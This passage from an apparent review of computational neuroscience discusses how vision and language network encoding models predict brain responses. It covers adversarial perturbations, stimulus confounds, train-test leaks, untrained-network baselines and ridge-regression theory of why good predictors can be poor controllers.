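A shortcut learned by the backbone may not affect the brain prediction, because the regression can give the features behind it little weight. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) describes two possibilities. Fitting to brain data may suppress the features peculiar to one network and keep those it shares with the brain, in which case models that predict the brain equally well should behave alike. Or the regression may use whichever features best predict responses to the fitting images, including fragile ones unrelated to the brain, in which case equally accurate models could behave very differently.

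They tested this by searching for tiny changes to an image that would alter a model's prediction. For an image $x$, a voxel $i$ and a change to the pixels $\delta$, they define adversarial sensitivity as

$$s_i = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left|\hat{y}_i(x+\delta) - \hat{y}_i(x)\right|$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A high value means that a small change can shift the prediction a long way. To find the change, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels in the direction that altered the prediction fastest. They did this once to raise the prediction and once to lower it, and kept the larger effect.

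The mapping is a weighted sum, so the change in the prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x+\delta) - \hat{y}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,[z_j(x+\delta) - z_j(x)]$$

For the invented site with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, an image with feature values 2, 1 and 3 had a predicted response of 1.8. Suppose an invisible change to the image moves the features to 2.5, 0.4 and 3. The prediction rises by 0.4 + 0.3, to 2.5. If the second feature had instead risen to 1.6, the two effects would have nearly cancelled, and the prediction would have risen by only 0.1. A prediction is therefore fragile only if the features change easily and the weights make the effects of those changes add up.

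McNeal and Ratan Murty built encoding models from 14 pre-trained networks, using four people's brain responses to 1,000 photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each shown three times. The responses came from the FFA, the extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds to scenes. For most tests they set $\epsilon$ to 5, which was below the level people could detect, according to pilot data from a discrimination task. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an image has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, that allows a typical change of about 1.3 per cent of the full range per value.

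The 14 models predicted brain responses to held-out photographs almost equally well but differed widely in sensitivity. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025), an earlier conference report on the work, gives the normalised variance across models as 0.002 for accuracy and 0.025 for sensitivity, about twelve times as much. Every standard model was highly sensitive even at $\epsilon = 1$, the smallest budget tested. In one example, a barely visible change to a face image pushed the FFA response predicted from a version of CLIP far outside its normal range. Shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect, so the result depended on the exact pattern of the change.

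Sensitivity is useful only for comparing models of similar accuracy, because a model that predicted the same response to every image would have zero sensitivity but would be useless.

#### Changes that fool one model but not another

McNeal and Ratan Murty next took the change that most affected one model and applied it to the others. They used the average prediction for 50 well-predicted voxels in each person and region. Among standard networks, a change that strongly affected one model had little effect on the others. The sets of pixel changes to which each model was most sensitive also barely overlapped.

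This is strong evidence that the mapping does not filter out a network's peculiarities, and it requires no new brain recordings. The 14 models make similar predictions for ordinary photographs but different ones for altered photographs that look identical to the originals. If one model predicts that an altered photograph will evoke a very different response and another predicts almost no change in the same voxels, at least one of them must be wrong.

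The disagreement does not show which predictions are wrong. McNeal and Ratan Murty established that encoding models inherit the fragility of their networks. The claim that the brain does not use the fragile features is an inference from their plausible assumption that the brain barely responds to invisible changes. They did not test this assumption by showing the altered images to anyone in a scanner.

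McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested versions of ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained, to different degrees, to withstand altered images. These robust models' predictions were much more stable than those of standard models. Changes designed for standard models hardly affected them, while changes designed for them carried over better to other models, especially other robust ones. When larger changes were allowed, so that each model's prediction shifted by the same amount, the images altered for the robust models changed in ways that made sense. To raise or lower the predicted FFA response, the method made an image look more or less like a face. For the EBA it emphasised or removed body parts, and for the PPA it turned people into background scenery. Standard models' predictions shifted by the same amount after changes too small to alter how the image looked.

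McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks come closer to the directions along which the brain's responses change. The meaningful images support this, but the transfer between robust models is weaker evidence, because these networks share one architecture and one learning rule and may agree only because they are so similar. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* also gives reason for caution, although it measures robustness to shifted images rather than to targeted changes. In higher visual areas, more robust networks resembled the brain more closely when the comparison used responses to synthetic images, but not when it used responses to natural images.

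In the conference report, adversarial training lowered accuracy on brain data, whereas Ren and Bashivan had found that it helped at almost every site in monkey V4. Sparse mappings, which rely on only a few features, also reduced the fragility. McNeal and colleagues found that they made the models up to 51 per cent more stable, by their measure, without reducing accuracy. The fragile features come from the network, but the regression helps determine how much they affect the prediction.

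### Do neurons respond to images that fool a classifier?

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed altered images to two macaques and recorded from their face patches, which are clusters of face-selective neurons in IT. They altered human faces to resemble monkey faces, monkey faces to resemble human ones, and noise patterns to resemble human faces. One method changed the pixels until a group of 14 classifiers gave the wrong answer. Other methods blended the image with one from the target category or used an encoding model of the neurons as a guide.

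The size of a change is given here as its mean squared error, the average squared change in pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. The classifiers mistook half of the human faces for monkey faces at an error of 2.1, a typical change of about 1.4 grey levels per pixel. The smallest change shown to the monkeys had an error of 200, or about 14 grey levels, and was barely perceptible. The largest had an error of 800.

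Even at that level, images designed to fool the classifiers had almost no effect on the neurons or on people who sorted the same images. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the category from the recorded responses, and it labelled 0.6 per cent of the altered noise patterns as faces, against 0.4 per cent of the unaltered ones. Other methods did succeed, and the most effective one made people mistake half of the human faces for monkey faces at an error of 750. The team estimated that the threshold for primates was over 100 times that for the classifiers, but they caution that this ratio is probably too high, because a researcher can optimise an image against a network much more directly than against a brain.

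The neurons and the human observers largely agreed. Among the most heavily altered images, those that shifted the neurons' category also tended to mislead people, about as consistently as differences between individuals allow. In five of six image-by-image comparisons, the classifiers agreed less with monkeys or humans than monkeys and humans agreed with each other.

Yuan and colleagues then fitted encoding models to the neurons' responses, leaving out whole categories of images. The models predicted responses to new images well if the regression had included other images from the same category, but much less well if it had not. Models fitted on one category of unaltered images did about as badly on another unaltered category as models fitted on unaltered images did on altered ones. This result held for eight networks, including a vision transformer and two designed to resemble the brain,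 and for four kinds of regression. Shortcuts alone therefore cannot explain the failure on altered images, since a change of category was enough to cause a similar failure.

The recordings make it more likely that the brain ignores the fragile features, because changes that completely misled the classifiers barely affected the responses of face neurons. But those changes were designed to alter a category label, whereas McNeal and Ratan Murty's were designed to alter a predicted response. The images that Yuan and colleagues made with an encoding model did shift some neurons and mislead many people, so the brain responds to at least some of the features in such a model. However, their changes were far larger than the ones that shifted McNeal and Ratan Murty's predictions. Recording brain responses to the invisible changes would test directly whether the brain ignores them.

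### Sharpened images in mouse cortex

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization under Augmented Stimuli*, Kasagi, Hieda and colleagues (2026) worked with digital twins, which are encoding models trained largely or wholly on neural recordings and used for simulated experiments. To find images that would give better data, they tried various image transformations on convolutional models of mouse visual cortex, then showed selected transformations to real mice.

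Two of the transformations strengthened the neurons' responses and sped up the training of new digital twins. For a third, sharpening, the recordings consistently failed to match the predictions. Sharpening exaggerates edges and fine detail, or high spatial frequencies. Kasagi and colleagues think the mismatch probably comes from convolutional networks' bias towards such detail. As evidence, they report that models with a more suitable sensitivity to coarse and fine detail did predict the responses to sharpened images.

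That comparison makes the explanation plausible but doesn't rule out others. Kasagi and colleagues conclude that a recurrent model, in which activity feeds back into later steps of the computation, matches mouse cortex better than convolutional networks or vision transformers do. These models differ in more than their sensitivity to fine detail, so another difference could explain why the recurrent model does better. The result also suggests that some misleading features don't come from learning to classify photographs. A network's design can favour fine detail even when the network is trained on neural recordings.

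### Do better classifiers make worse models of IT?

If networks improve at classification partly by finding more shortcuts, the most accurate ones might predict the brain less well. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reported such a decline in three sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score, and again when they tested 135 networks on recordings from face-selective areas in two monkeys.

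The monkeys in these recordings looked at many different points in each picture, so each neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene it responds to, fell on a different patch each time. This produced a map of which parts of a picture excited each site. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to some other objects, and to surroundings that usually go with a face, but the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Training without labels and adversarial training did not reduce this mismatch.

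The recordings are limited because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the sites were in areas chosen for their response to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. The Brain-Score results make it less likely that the choice of sites caused the decline, because those recordings came from object-selective neurons. Linsley and colleagues also retrained six networks to base their decisions on the parts of photographs that people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others, which suggests that the decline came more from the training than from the architecture.

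Two later studies support a decline in similarity to the brain at higher accuracy. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that better classifiers predicted IT better up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and worse beyond it. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that classified more accurately than people, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. The most accurate networks also used parts of images that people did not consider important, such as background textures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with neurons by their category decisions. Among 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to be less similar to monkey V4 and IT (correlation −0.70).

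Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found instead that the match to neural recordings levelled off as training grew, at about 0.48 out of a maximum of 1. The match to the pattern of errors that primates make when recognising objects kept improving. They trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images, whereas many earlier comparisons used ready-made networks that differed in several ways at once. Gokce and colleagues later found that ready-made networks from the public library that Linsley's team had used followed the same levelling curve.

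Gokce and Schrimpf's better classifiers made more human-like errors, while Linsley's better classifiers relied on less human-like parts of the image. Both findings can be true because a network can confuse the same objects as a person does and still use different evidence to tell them apart.

Whether the curve falls or flattens matters for the argument about shortcuts. If better classifiers moved away from the features that IT uses, we would expect the curve to fall. A plateau could have the same cause, but it could also come from the regression that maps network features to brain responses. Gokce and colleagues found that the number of brain responses used to fit the regression affected the score more than the scale of the network's training did. If the regression is limited by too little neural data, networks with very different features could all level off at about the same score.

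## Can a high score come from the stimuli or the test split?

An experiment can contain shortcuts of its own, which retraining the network on different photographs would not remove. If two properties of the test images vary together, a model that tracks the wrong one can predict brain responses as well as a model that tracks the one that drives them. And if the fitting and test data share something besides the stimuli's effect on the brain, a model can score well by predicting that alone.

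### Two properties that vary together

Suppose a site fires 10 spikes per second for round objects and 2 for angular ones, whether or not they are glossy. An experimenter shows it 100 glossy round objects, such as billiard balls, and 100 matte angular ones, such as bricks. A model that detects only gloss predicts 10 for every billiard ball and 2 for every brick. Both this model and one that detects roundness get all 200 responses right. As with the cows on grass, a random split can't distinguish the two models.

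To separate them, the experimenter has to add matte round objects, such as tennis balls, and glossy angular ones, such as glass cubes. With 50 objects of each of the four kinds, the roundness model still predicts every response correctly. The gloss model predicts only half of them correctly, and its correlation with the responses is 0.

Ordinary photographs usually fall between these extremes. If 90 of the 100 round objects are glossy and 90 of the 100 angular ones are matte, the gloss model's predictions correlate with the responses at 0.8. Its predictions differ from the correct model's for only 20 of the 200 images, so noise in a few responses can hide much of the difference.

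### When unlike systems look alike

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed how badly such coincidences can mislead. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much each system's responses differ between every pair of stimuli, then correlates the two systems' lists of differences. It needs no fitted mapping, so researchers can compare a network with a brain directly. But the lists do not record which property made two stimuli evoke different responses. In the billiard-ball experiment, a system that encodes only gloss and one that encodes only roundness would produce the same list.

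The team trained copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on small photographs in ten categories. One copy learned from the ordinary photographs. The others learned from photographs with a single pixel added to each, at a position that indicated the photograph's category. These copies classified perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance without it.

For one of these copies, the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network represented as similar. On images with the pixel, this copy's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to how the ordinary network arranged the categories.

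They found the same with published recordings from macaque IT. A network that relied entirely on a small patch added to each picture matched the IT responses as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures.

The researchers chose the pixel positions in these simulations to fit the data, so the results show that a misleading match is possible, not that it is common. In a further, less contrived simulation, they placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate things near the bottom of the picture and inanimate things near the top. Dujmović and colleagues argue that real image sets have a similar structure. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so systems that use different properties may still arrange the categories alike.

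One control is to adjust for the similarity of the images themselves. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that even networks with random weights can look alike, because similarities among the input images carry over into their representations. After the adjustment, two random networks looked much less alike than a pre-trained network and its fine-tuned version. But this adjustment removes only the confounds that a researcher has measured, so Dujmović and colleagues doubt that it is enough for complex images, where many confounds are unknown. In a 2024 workshop version of the work, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, they encourage researchers to manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. Crossing gloss with shape would be one example.

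*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) introduced tests for RSA that resample both the subjects and the stimuli, so that a conclusion should hold for new people and new images. Resampling protects against a lucky draw of images but not against a confound in the whole collection, because the resampled images still contain it. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many users of RSA claim only that two systems arrange stimuli similarly, not that they work in the same way. Their objection does not apply to this weaker claim.

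### Predicting visual cortex from captions

The content of a photograph is correlated with how people describe it, and this correlation is enough to predict much of the activity in high-level visual cortex. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 captioned photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They had fMRI responses to these photographs from four people and spikes from six macaques, recorded in IT in five animals and in V1 in one. They gave the photographs to vision networks and five captions per photograph to language models trained only on text, then averaged the language models' features across the captions. They fitted encoding models in the usual way and took each network's best layer.

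| Recorded area | Average score, vision networks | Average score, language models given captions |
|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

The language models reached 91 per cent of the vision networks' score in human high-level cortex and 77 per cent in macaque IT, without receiving any pixels. Their low scores in early visual areas make it unlikely that they succeeded just by giving the regression many features.

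Earlier human results of this kind had led some researchers to suggest that language shapes human visual cortex. Conwell and colleagues reject that inference because captions also predict IT in macaques, which have no language. The team also predicted the human responses from macaque IT, the best vision network and the best language model together. Of the variance the three explained, 67 per cent was shared between macaque IT and at least one of the models. The vision network alone accounted for 18.4 per cent and the language model alone for 14.6 per cent, so the specifically human part did not depend mainly on language. Conwell and colleagues think both kinds of model pick up the statistical structure of the visual world, which text reflects because people write about what they see.

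A less generous reading is that a caption mostly lists objects, which give a regression a good deal of information about the shapes and textures in the picture. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* supports this for ventral visual cortex, where nouns alone predicted responses to short video clips well and verbs alone did not. The same reasoning would explain why Yamins and colleagues' hypothetical observer, which had only the category labels, partly succeeded in IT.

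Both readings may be partly right, but under either one, a high score in IT is weak evidence that a network processes images as the brain does. A useful control would be a set of photographs that share a caption but look very different. A language model predicts the same response to all of them, so any reliable differences in the brain's responses must come from something the caption leaves out. Conwell and colleagues want new data from both species on concepts that require language and can't be learned from image statistics alone. They also caution that the human and monkey data differ in recording method and task, and that the monkeys have limited experience of natural scenes.

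### Neighbouring data on both sides of the split

Even well-chosen stimuli can produce misleading scores if information leaks between the fitting and test data. For example, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed fMRI recordings of people reading short passages one sentence at a time. Previous studies had randomly assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets, so three sentences of a passage might be in the fitting set and the fourth in the test set. But fMRI responses recorded close together in time resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the words.

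To measure the effect, they built a model with no information about language. It gave similar features to sentences from the same passage and unrelated features to sentences from different passages. A regression can use these features to learn a passage's typical level of activity from three of its sentences and predict the activity for the fourth. This model outperformed GPT-2 XL, the language model that had previously done best on the data. It accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments, and 62.7 per cent in the other.

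Holding out whole passages fixes this leak and leaves the wordless model with no predictive power. The leak had also distorted the comparison between layers of GPT-2 XL. Early and late layers scored highest with the random split, but intermediate layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. Across layers, scores from the two splits correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

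In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the work to three datasets and more than 40 models. An influential study of the same datasets had concluded that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. With proper splits, Hadidi and colleagues no longer found this relation among models that take context into account. Simple features (the position of a word or sentence, the number of words and, in one dataset, fixed word vectors) accounted for over 80 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. Studies therefore need baselines built from simple features as well as proper splits.

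Nastase (2025), who builds such models, reviewed a preprint of this work in *Open reviews*, accepting the criticism of random splits but warning against extending it to the whole field. Most of the studies Nastase checked had split their data properly. The three datasets are also small and unusual, and other groups have found the relation with next-word prediction in larger ones, including fMRI from 100 people. The published paper limits its conclusions accordingly. Hadidi and colleagues found random splits in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets.

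Vision experiments have leaks too, such as the recording-day effect that Gifford and colleagues found. Another arises when researchers show the same picture many times and include some showings in the training set and others in the test set, so that a model can learn the picture instead of its category. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examines this in models that identify objects from electrical signals recorded on the scalp. The leak inflated accuracy most for the most accurate models and for the categories that were hardest to identify. Researchers can control for it by keeping all showings of a picture in the same set.

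A leak can also be large enough that a decoder scores about as well without brain data. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, examined a decoder that identifies the words a person is hearing from magnetic fields measured outside the head. It processed all the words in a sentence together, using a three-second window of the recording for each word. The windows overlap, which reveals the time between words and therefore roughly how long each word lasted. On the 50 most common words, the decoder was 22.3 per cent accurate with real recordings and 22.0 per cent accurate with an artificial signal that contained no brain data. When the researchers processed each window separately, accuracy on real recordings fell to 9.5 per cent. Running the whole procedure on a signal with no brain data is an easy check that would also catch leaks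 nobody had thought of.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights. If it matches the brain equally well, training cannot explain the match. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position fully explained an untrained GPT-2 XL's ability to predict brain responses. In vision, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) and Kazemian and colleagues (2025) reported that untrained convolutional networks could rival or beat trained ones as models of visual cortex. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, also found an advantage for untrained networks and traced it to how the analysis normalised the fMRI data.

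The analysis used RSA with correlation distance, which treats two images as similar if they evoke similar patterns across voxels. But some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image. If this shared profile stays in the data, the similarity of two patterns depends mostly on how strongly each image drives the profile. In V1, that strength follows the image's contrast more than its brightness. Overall response strength also dominated the untrained network's features, more than the trained network's, so the differences it found between images matched the brain's better. The two networks predicted the strength itself about equally well.

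Subtracting each voxel's average within a recording session removes the shared profile. Leutenegger compared three ways of normalising the responses, using a small convolutional network and two fMRI datasets, THINGS (pictures of objects) and the Natural Scenes Dataset. The numbers are the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's.

| Normalisation of voxel responses | THINGS (3 people) | Natural Scenes Dataset (8 people) |
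|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Across all trials of the experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Normalising across the whole experiment was not enough in THINGS, because all 720 test images came from one session and still shared its profile. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the images were spread over 30 sessions.

With a fitted regression, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in both datasets. The regression gives each voxel its own constant, the $b$ in the mapping, which absorbs the shared profile. Leutenegger had predicted that leaving the profile in would make the untrained network score higher in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and it did for all eight people. The explanation is therefore convincing for that dataset, but a small advantage in THINGS remains unexplained, and 24 of the study's 88 advance predictions failed. The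 study explains Leutenegger's earlier result but does not settle whether the same choice explains the other two reports.

Leutenegger does not conclude that RSA is invalid. RSA and regression measure different things, and a benchmark may have good reason to keep the shared profile. But a ranking that depends on the choice should be reported with results under the alternatives, and preferably replicated on a second dataset.

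The study also included a much simpler baseline, a regression on only the brightness and local contrast of each part of the image. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with images divided into a 4 by 4 grid, the baseline's predictions correlated with V1 responses at 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. The baseline also scored higher in THINGS. The network was small and trained on images only 32 pixels wide, so a stronger one might beat the baseline. Until a network does so on the same data, its V1 score could reflect little more than brightness and contrast.

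## What errors enter when network units are mapped to recorded sites?

A model can fail on new images even if the network contains the features that a site responds to and the photographs make those features distinguishable, because the regression may give the features the wrong weights. Because linear regression is simple, we can calculate where such errors arise and which test images reveal them.

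### Many sets of weights fit the same responses

The invented site has weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 and a constant of 0.4. If an experimenter shows it only two images, with feature values (2, 1, 3) and (4, 2, 5), its responses are 1.8 and 3.1. Weights of 1.8, −2.5 and 0.1 with the same constant give the same two responses, because the second feature is half the first in both images and the changes to their weights cancel. But on a new image with values (3, 0, 1), the site's response is 2.9 and the alternative weights predict 5.9. Measuring the original two responses more precisely would not help, because both sets of weights predict the same responses to those images.

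Real experiments have the same problem on a larger scale. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted models of sites in macaque IT to 800 photographs. The last layer of ResNet-50 before classification has 2,048 units, so with 800 photographs there are at least 1,248 independent ways to change the weights on that layer without changing any prediction for those photographs. Earlier layers have many more units. *Disentangling Superpositions* describes a similar ambiguity in models that predict fMRI responses to spoken stories. Different combinations of features can produce identical predictions, so the weights are a poor guide to what a voxel responds to.

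### What a penalty does to the weights

Ridge regression resolves the ambiguity by minimising the sum of the squared prediction errors plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared weights. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the feature values of one image, and let $y$ hold the site's responses, with the averages subtracted from both. The solution is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

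where $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when features outnumber images. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial on linking the activity of two brain regions, call a penalty of this kind especially important when there are few samples relative to the number of neurons.

The solution is easier to read along the principal components of the features. These are uncorrelated directions in feature space, ranked by how much the images vary along them. Suppose the site's response really is a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Write $n$ for the number of images, $\lambda_i$ for the variance of the images along direction $i$, and $w_i$ for the site's true weight along that direction. If the experimenter could repeat the experiment many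 times with the same images, the fitted weight would have

$$\text{average} = \frac{n\lambda_i}{n\lambda_i+\alpha}\,w_i \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2\, n\lambda_i}{(n\lambda_i+\alpha)^2}$$

The average fitted weight shows the bias. Where the images vary a lot, the fraction is close to 1 and the regression recovers the true weight. Where they do not vary at all, the fitted weight is 0 however strongly the site responds to that feature. The variance measures how much noise in the responses moves the weight. Without a penalty it is $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$, which grows without limit as the images vary less. With a penalty it is largest where $n\lambda_i = \alpha$ and shrinks on either side. A ridge model therefore has reliable weights along the directions in which photographs vary most and noisy weights along a middle band. Along the directions in which they vary least, its weights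 are close to zero whether or not the site responds to them.

### Errors that photographs conceal

How much a wrong weight matters depends on the test images. If the directions are still uncorrelated in the test set, the average squared error, leaving aside noise in the test responses, is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^{\text{test}}\,(\hat{w}_i - w_i)^2$$

where $\lambda_i^{\text{test}}$ is the variance of the test images along direction $i$. An error in a weight therefore costs nothing along a direction in which the test images do not vary.

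A random split gives the test images the same variances as the fitting images. Without a penalty, the noise along direction $i$ then adds, on average, $\lambda_i \cdot \sigma^2/(n\lambda_i) = \sigma^2/n$ to the squared prediction error, which is the same for every direction. A large weight error along a direction in which the photographs barely vary therefore adds no more to the test error than a small weight error along one in which they vary a lot.

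Suppose a layer has an outline feature, with a variance of 1 across photographs, and a grain feature, which registers fine texture and has a variance of only 0.01. A site's true weights are 1 for outline and 0 for grain. The experimenter records its responses to 25 photographs, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.5, and fits the weights without a penalty. By the formula, the typical error is 0.3 for the outline weight and 3 for the grain weight, so the fit could easily give weights of 1 for outline and 3 for grain.

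Across photographs, the predictions have a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.09, and their correlation with the site's true responses is $1/\sqrt{1.09}$, or 0.96. In images where outline and grain both have a variance of 1, the variance of the predictions rises to 10 and the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. The squared correlation falls to about a ninth of its earlier value, a larger loss than any in MacaqueITBench. The weights are the same in both tests, and the squared error rises from 0.09 to 9 only because grain, which has the wrong weight, has a hundred times the variance in the new images.

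The error is worst when the experimenter uses the model to design images. The most efficient way to raise the predicted response is to change the features in proportion to their weights. With a weight of 1 on outline and 3 on grain, a step that raises outline by 1 and grain by 3 changes the prediction by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, while the site's response changes by 1.

Tuning the penalty does not remove the problem, because researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best score on held-out images of the same kind, and that score hardly depends on the grain weight.

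### A theory of why good predictors can be poor controllers

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) generalise this contrast in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Prediction depends on the product of the regression weights and the features of natural images, whereas control means changing an image's features in the direction of the weights. Natural images vary much less in fine detail than in coarse structure, so the regression can give fine detail a large weight with almost no effect on the prediction score. Images designed with that model then tend towards unnatural patterns that barely affect real neurons.

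The theory accounts for three results from control experiments. Accurate models can fail to drive neurons, the failing models tend to add fine detail, and some of them can still predict which of another model's images will drive neurons. The outline and grain example shows how the last result is possible. A model with weights of 1 and 0 makes images that differ only in outline. The model with weights of 1 and 3 predicts the responses to those images perfectly, because its wrong grain weight makes no difference when only outline varies.

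Wang and colleagues also use random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, to predict which directions will have the largest errors, given the number of images, the number of features and the noise. The ridge formulas show roughly why these quantities matter, because in them more images make the weights along weak directions reliable, and noisier responses increase the errors in every direction.

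The three results were already known, so explaining them supports the theory less than a successful new prediction would. Its predictions about sample size and noise could provide stronger support, but the work is a conference abstract and reports no test of them. The theory also assumes that a neuron's true preferences lie mostly along directions in which natural images vary. If a site responds to rare features, the main error is the ridge bias, which shrinks a weight that should be large.

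Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, met a similar problem with deep encoding models of neurons in macaque V1 and V4. Such models learn how responses change along the directions in which natural images vary, but learn little about other directions. Fisher information, a common measure of sensitivity, depends only on responses to tiny changes in the image, so it can pick out directions that the data barely constrain. Azeglio and colleagues replaced it with a measure that also includes larger differences between images and gives more weight to directions that carry information about natural images. The image features it identified depended less on the details of the fitted model.

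That approach uses only the model directions that the data support, but the others are not necessarily noise. In *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, 74 people judged which of two clusters of images was more coherent. Each pair of clusters came from a single dimension of cortical activity. Dimensions significantly related to people's judgements appeared throughout the range tested, not only among those with the highest variance. The study tested dimensions of brain activity rather than network features, but it gives reason to expect that some low-variance features matter to some sites.

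### A theory of the score on photographs

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out how large the error of a ridge regression should be on images of the same kind as the fitting set. The theory needs two facts about each direction $i$: the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which measures how strongly the network's activations vary along it, and the alignment $W_i$, the share of the neural responses that lies along it. The predicted error, as a fraction of the total squared response, is

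$$E = \sum_i W_i\,\frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(n\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ acts as an effective penalty. It solves the equation

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{n\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

and it stays above zero even without an explicit penalty if the network's activations vary along more directions than there are fitting images. The quantity $\gamma$ also depends on the eigenvalues and the number of images, and it scales every term alike. With 100 images and $\kappa$ equal to 1, the regression would leave about a ten-thousandth of the responses unexplained along outline, but about a quarter along grain. The score is therefore high when most of a site's response lies along directions in which the network's activations vary strongly.

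Canatar and colleagues compared the formula with regressions from 516 stages of 32 networks. The recordings from V1 and V2 used 135 texture images, and those from V4 and IT used 3,200 images of objects. The formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in error between stages in V4 and IT, and 90 per cent in V1 and V2.

Eigenvalues and alignment can vary separately, so Canatar and colleagues could combine the eigenvalues of one network with the alignment of another and calculate the resulting error. A trained ResNet-50 predicted IT better than an untrained one mainly because of its alignment, which gave a low error with either network's eigenvalues. The team found no strong relation in their data between dimensionality and prediction accuracy, although an earlier study had proposed that networks predict the brain better when their activity spreads over more dimensions. Under the team's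 formula, this relation need not hold, because a count of dimensions ignores alignment.

They also summarised how the error spreads over directions. Suppose one model has an error of 0.1 along each of four directions, and another has an error of 0.4 along a single direction. Both have a total error of 0.4, so they score the same on a random split. New images that vary much more along that single direction would worsen the second model's predictions far more. In V2, V4 and IT, adversarially trained networks predicted responses about as well as standard ones, but their error was concentrated in fewer directions. In V1, they predicted responses better in the early stages, again because of better alignment.

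The theory also implies that the ranking of networks can change with the number of fitting images. The error along weak directions hardly shrinks until there are many images, so a network whose alignment lies partly in those directions can overtake another as images are added. But the theory assumes noise-free responses and test images drawn from the same source as the fitting images. It explains what a score on a random split reflects, while the weighted sum of squared weight errors shows how the score can collapse on images from a different source.

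### Features from the wrong layer or the wrong place

The discussion so far assumed that the layer used in the regression contains the site's true features. If the researcher picks a layer that lacks them, the regression has to approximate them from other features. Early layers usually match V1, and late layers usually match IT. Canatar and colleagues traced the first match to eigenvalues better suited to V1 and the second to better alignment with IT. A poor choice of layer may be hard to notice. In V4, Ren and Bashivan found that layers that predicted responses to natural images equally well could differ widely on synthetic images.

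Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, point out a drawback of Brain-Score's practice of using the best layer for each brain area. The best layer for V1 may be halfway up one network, while the best layer for V4 comes from an earlier stage of another. High scores for individual areas are then weak evidence that either network processes an image in the same order as the brain.

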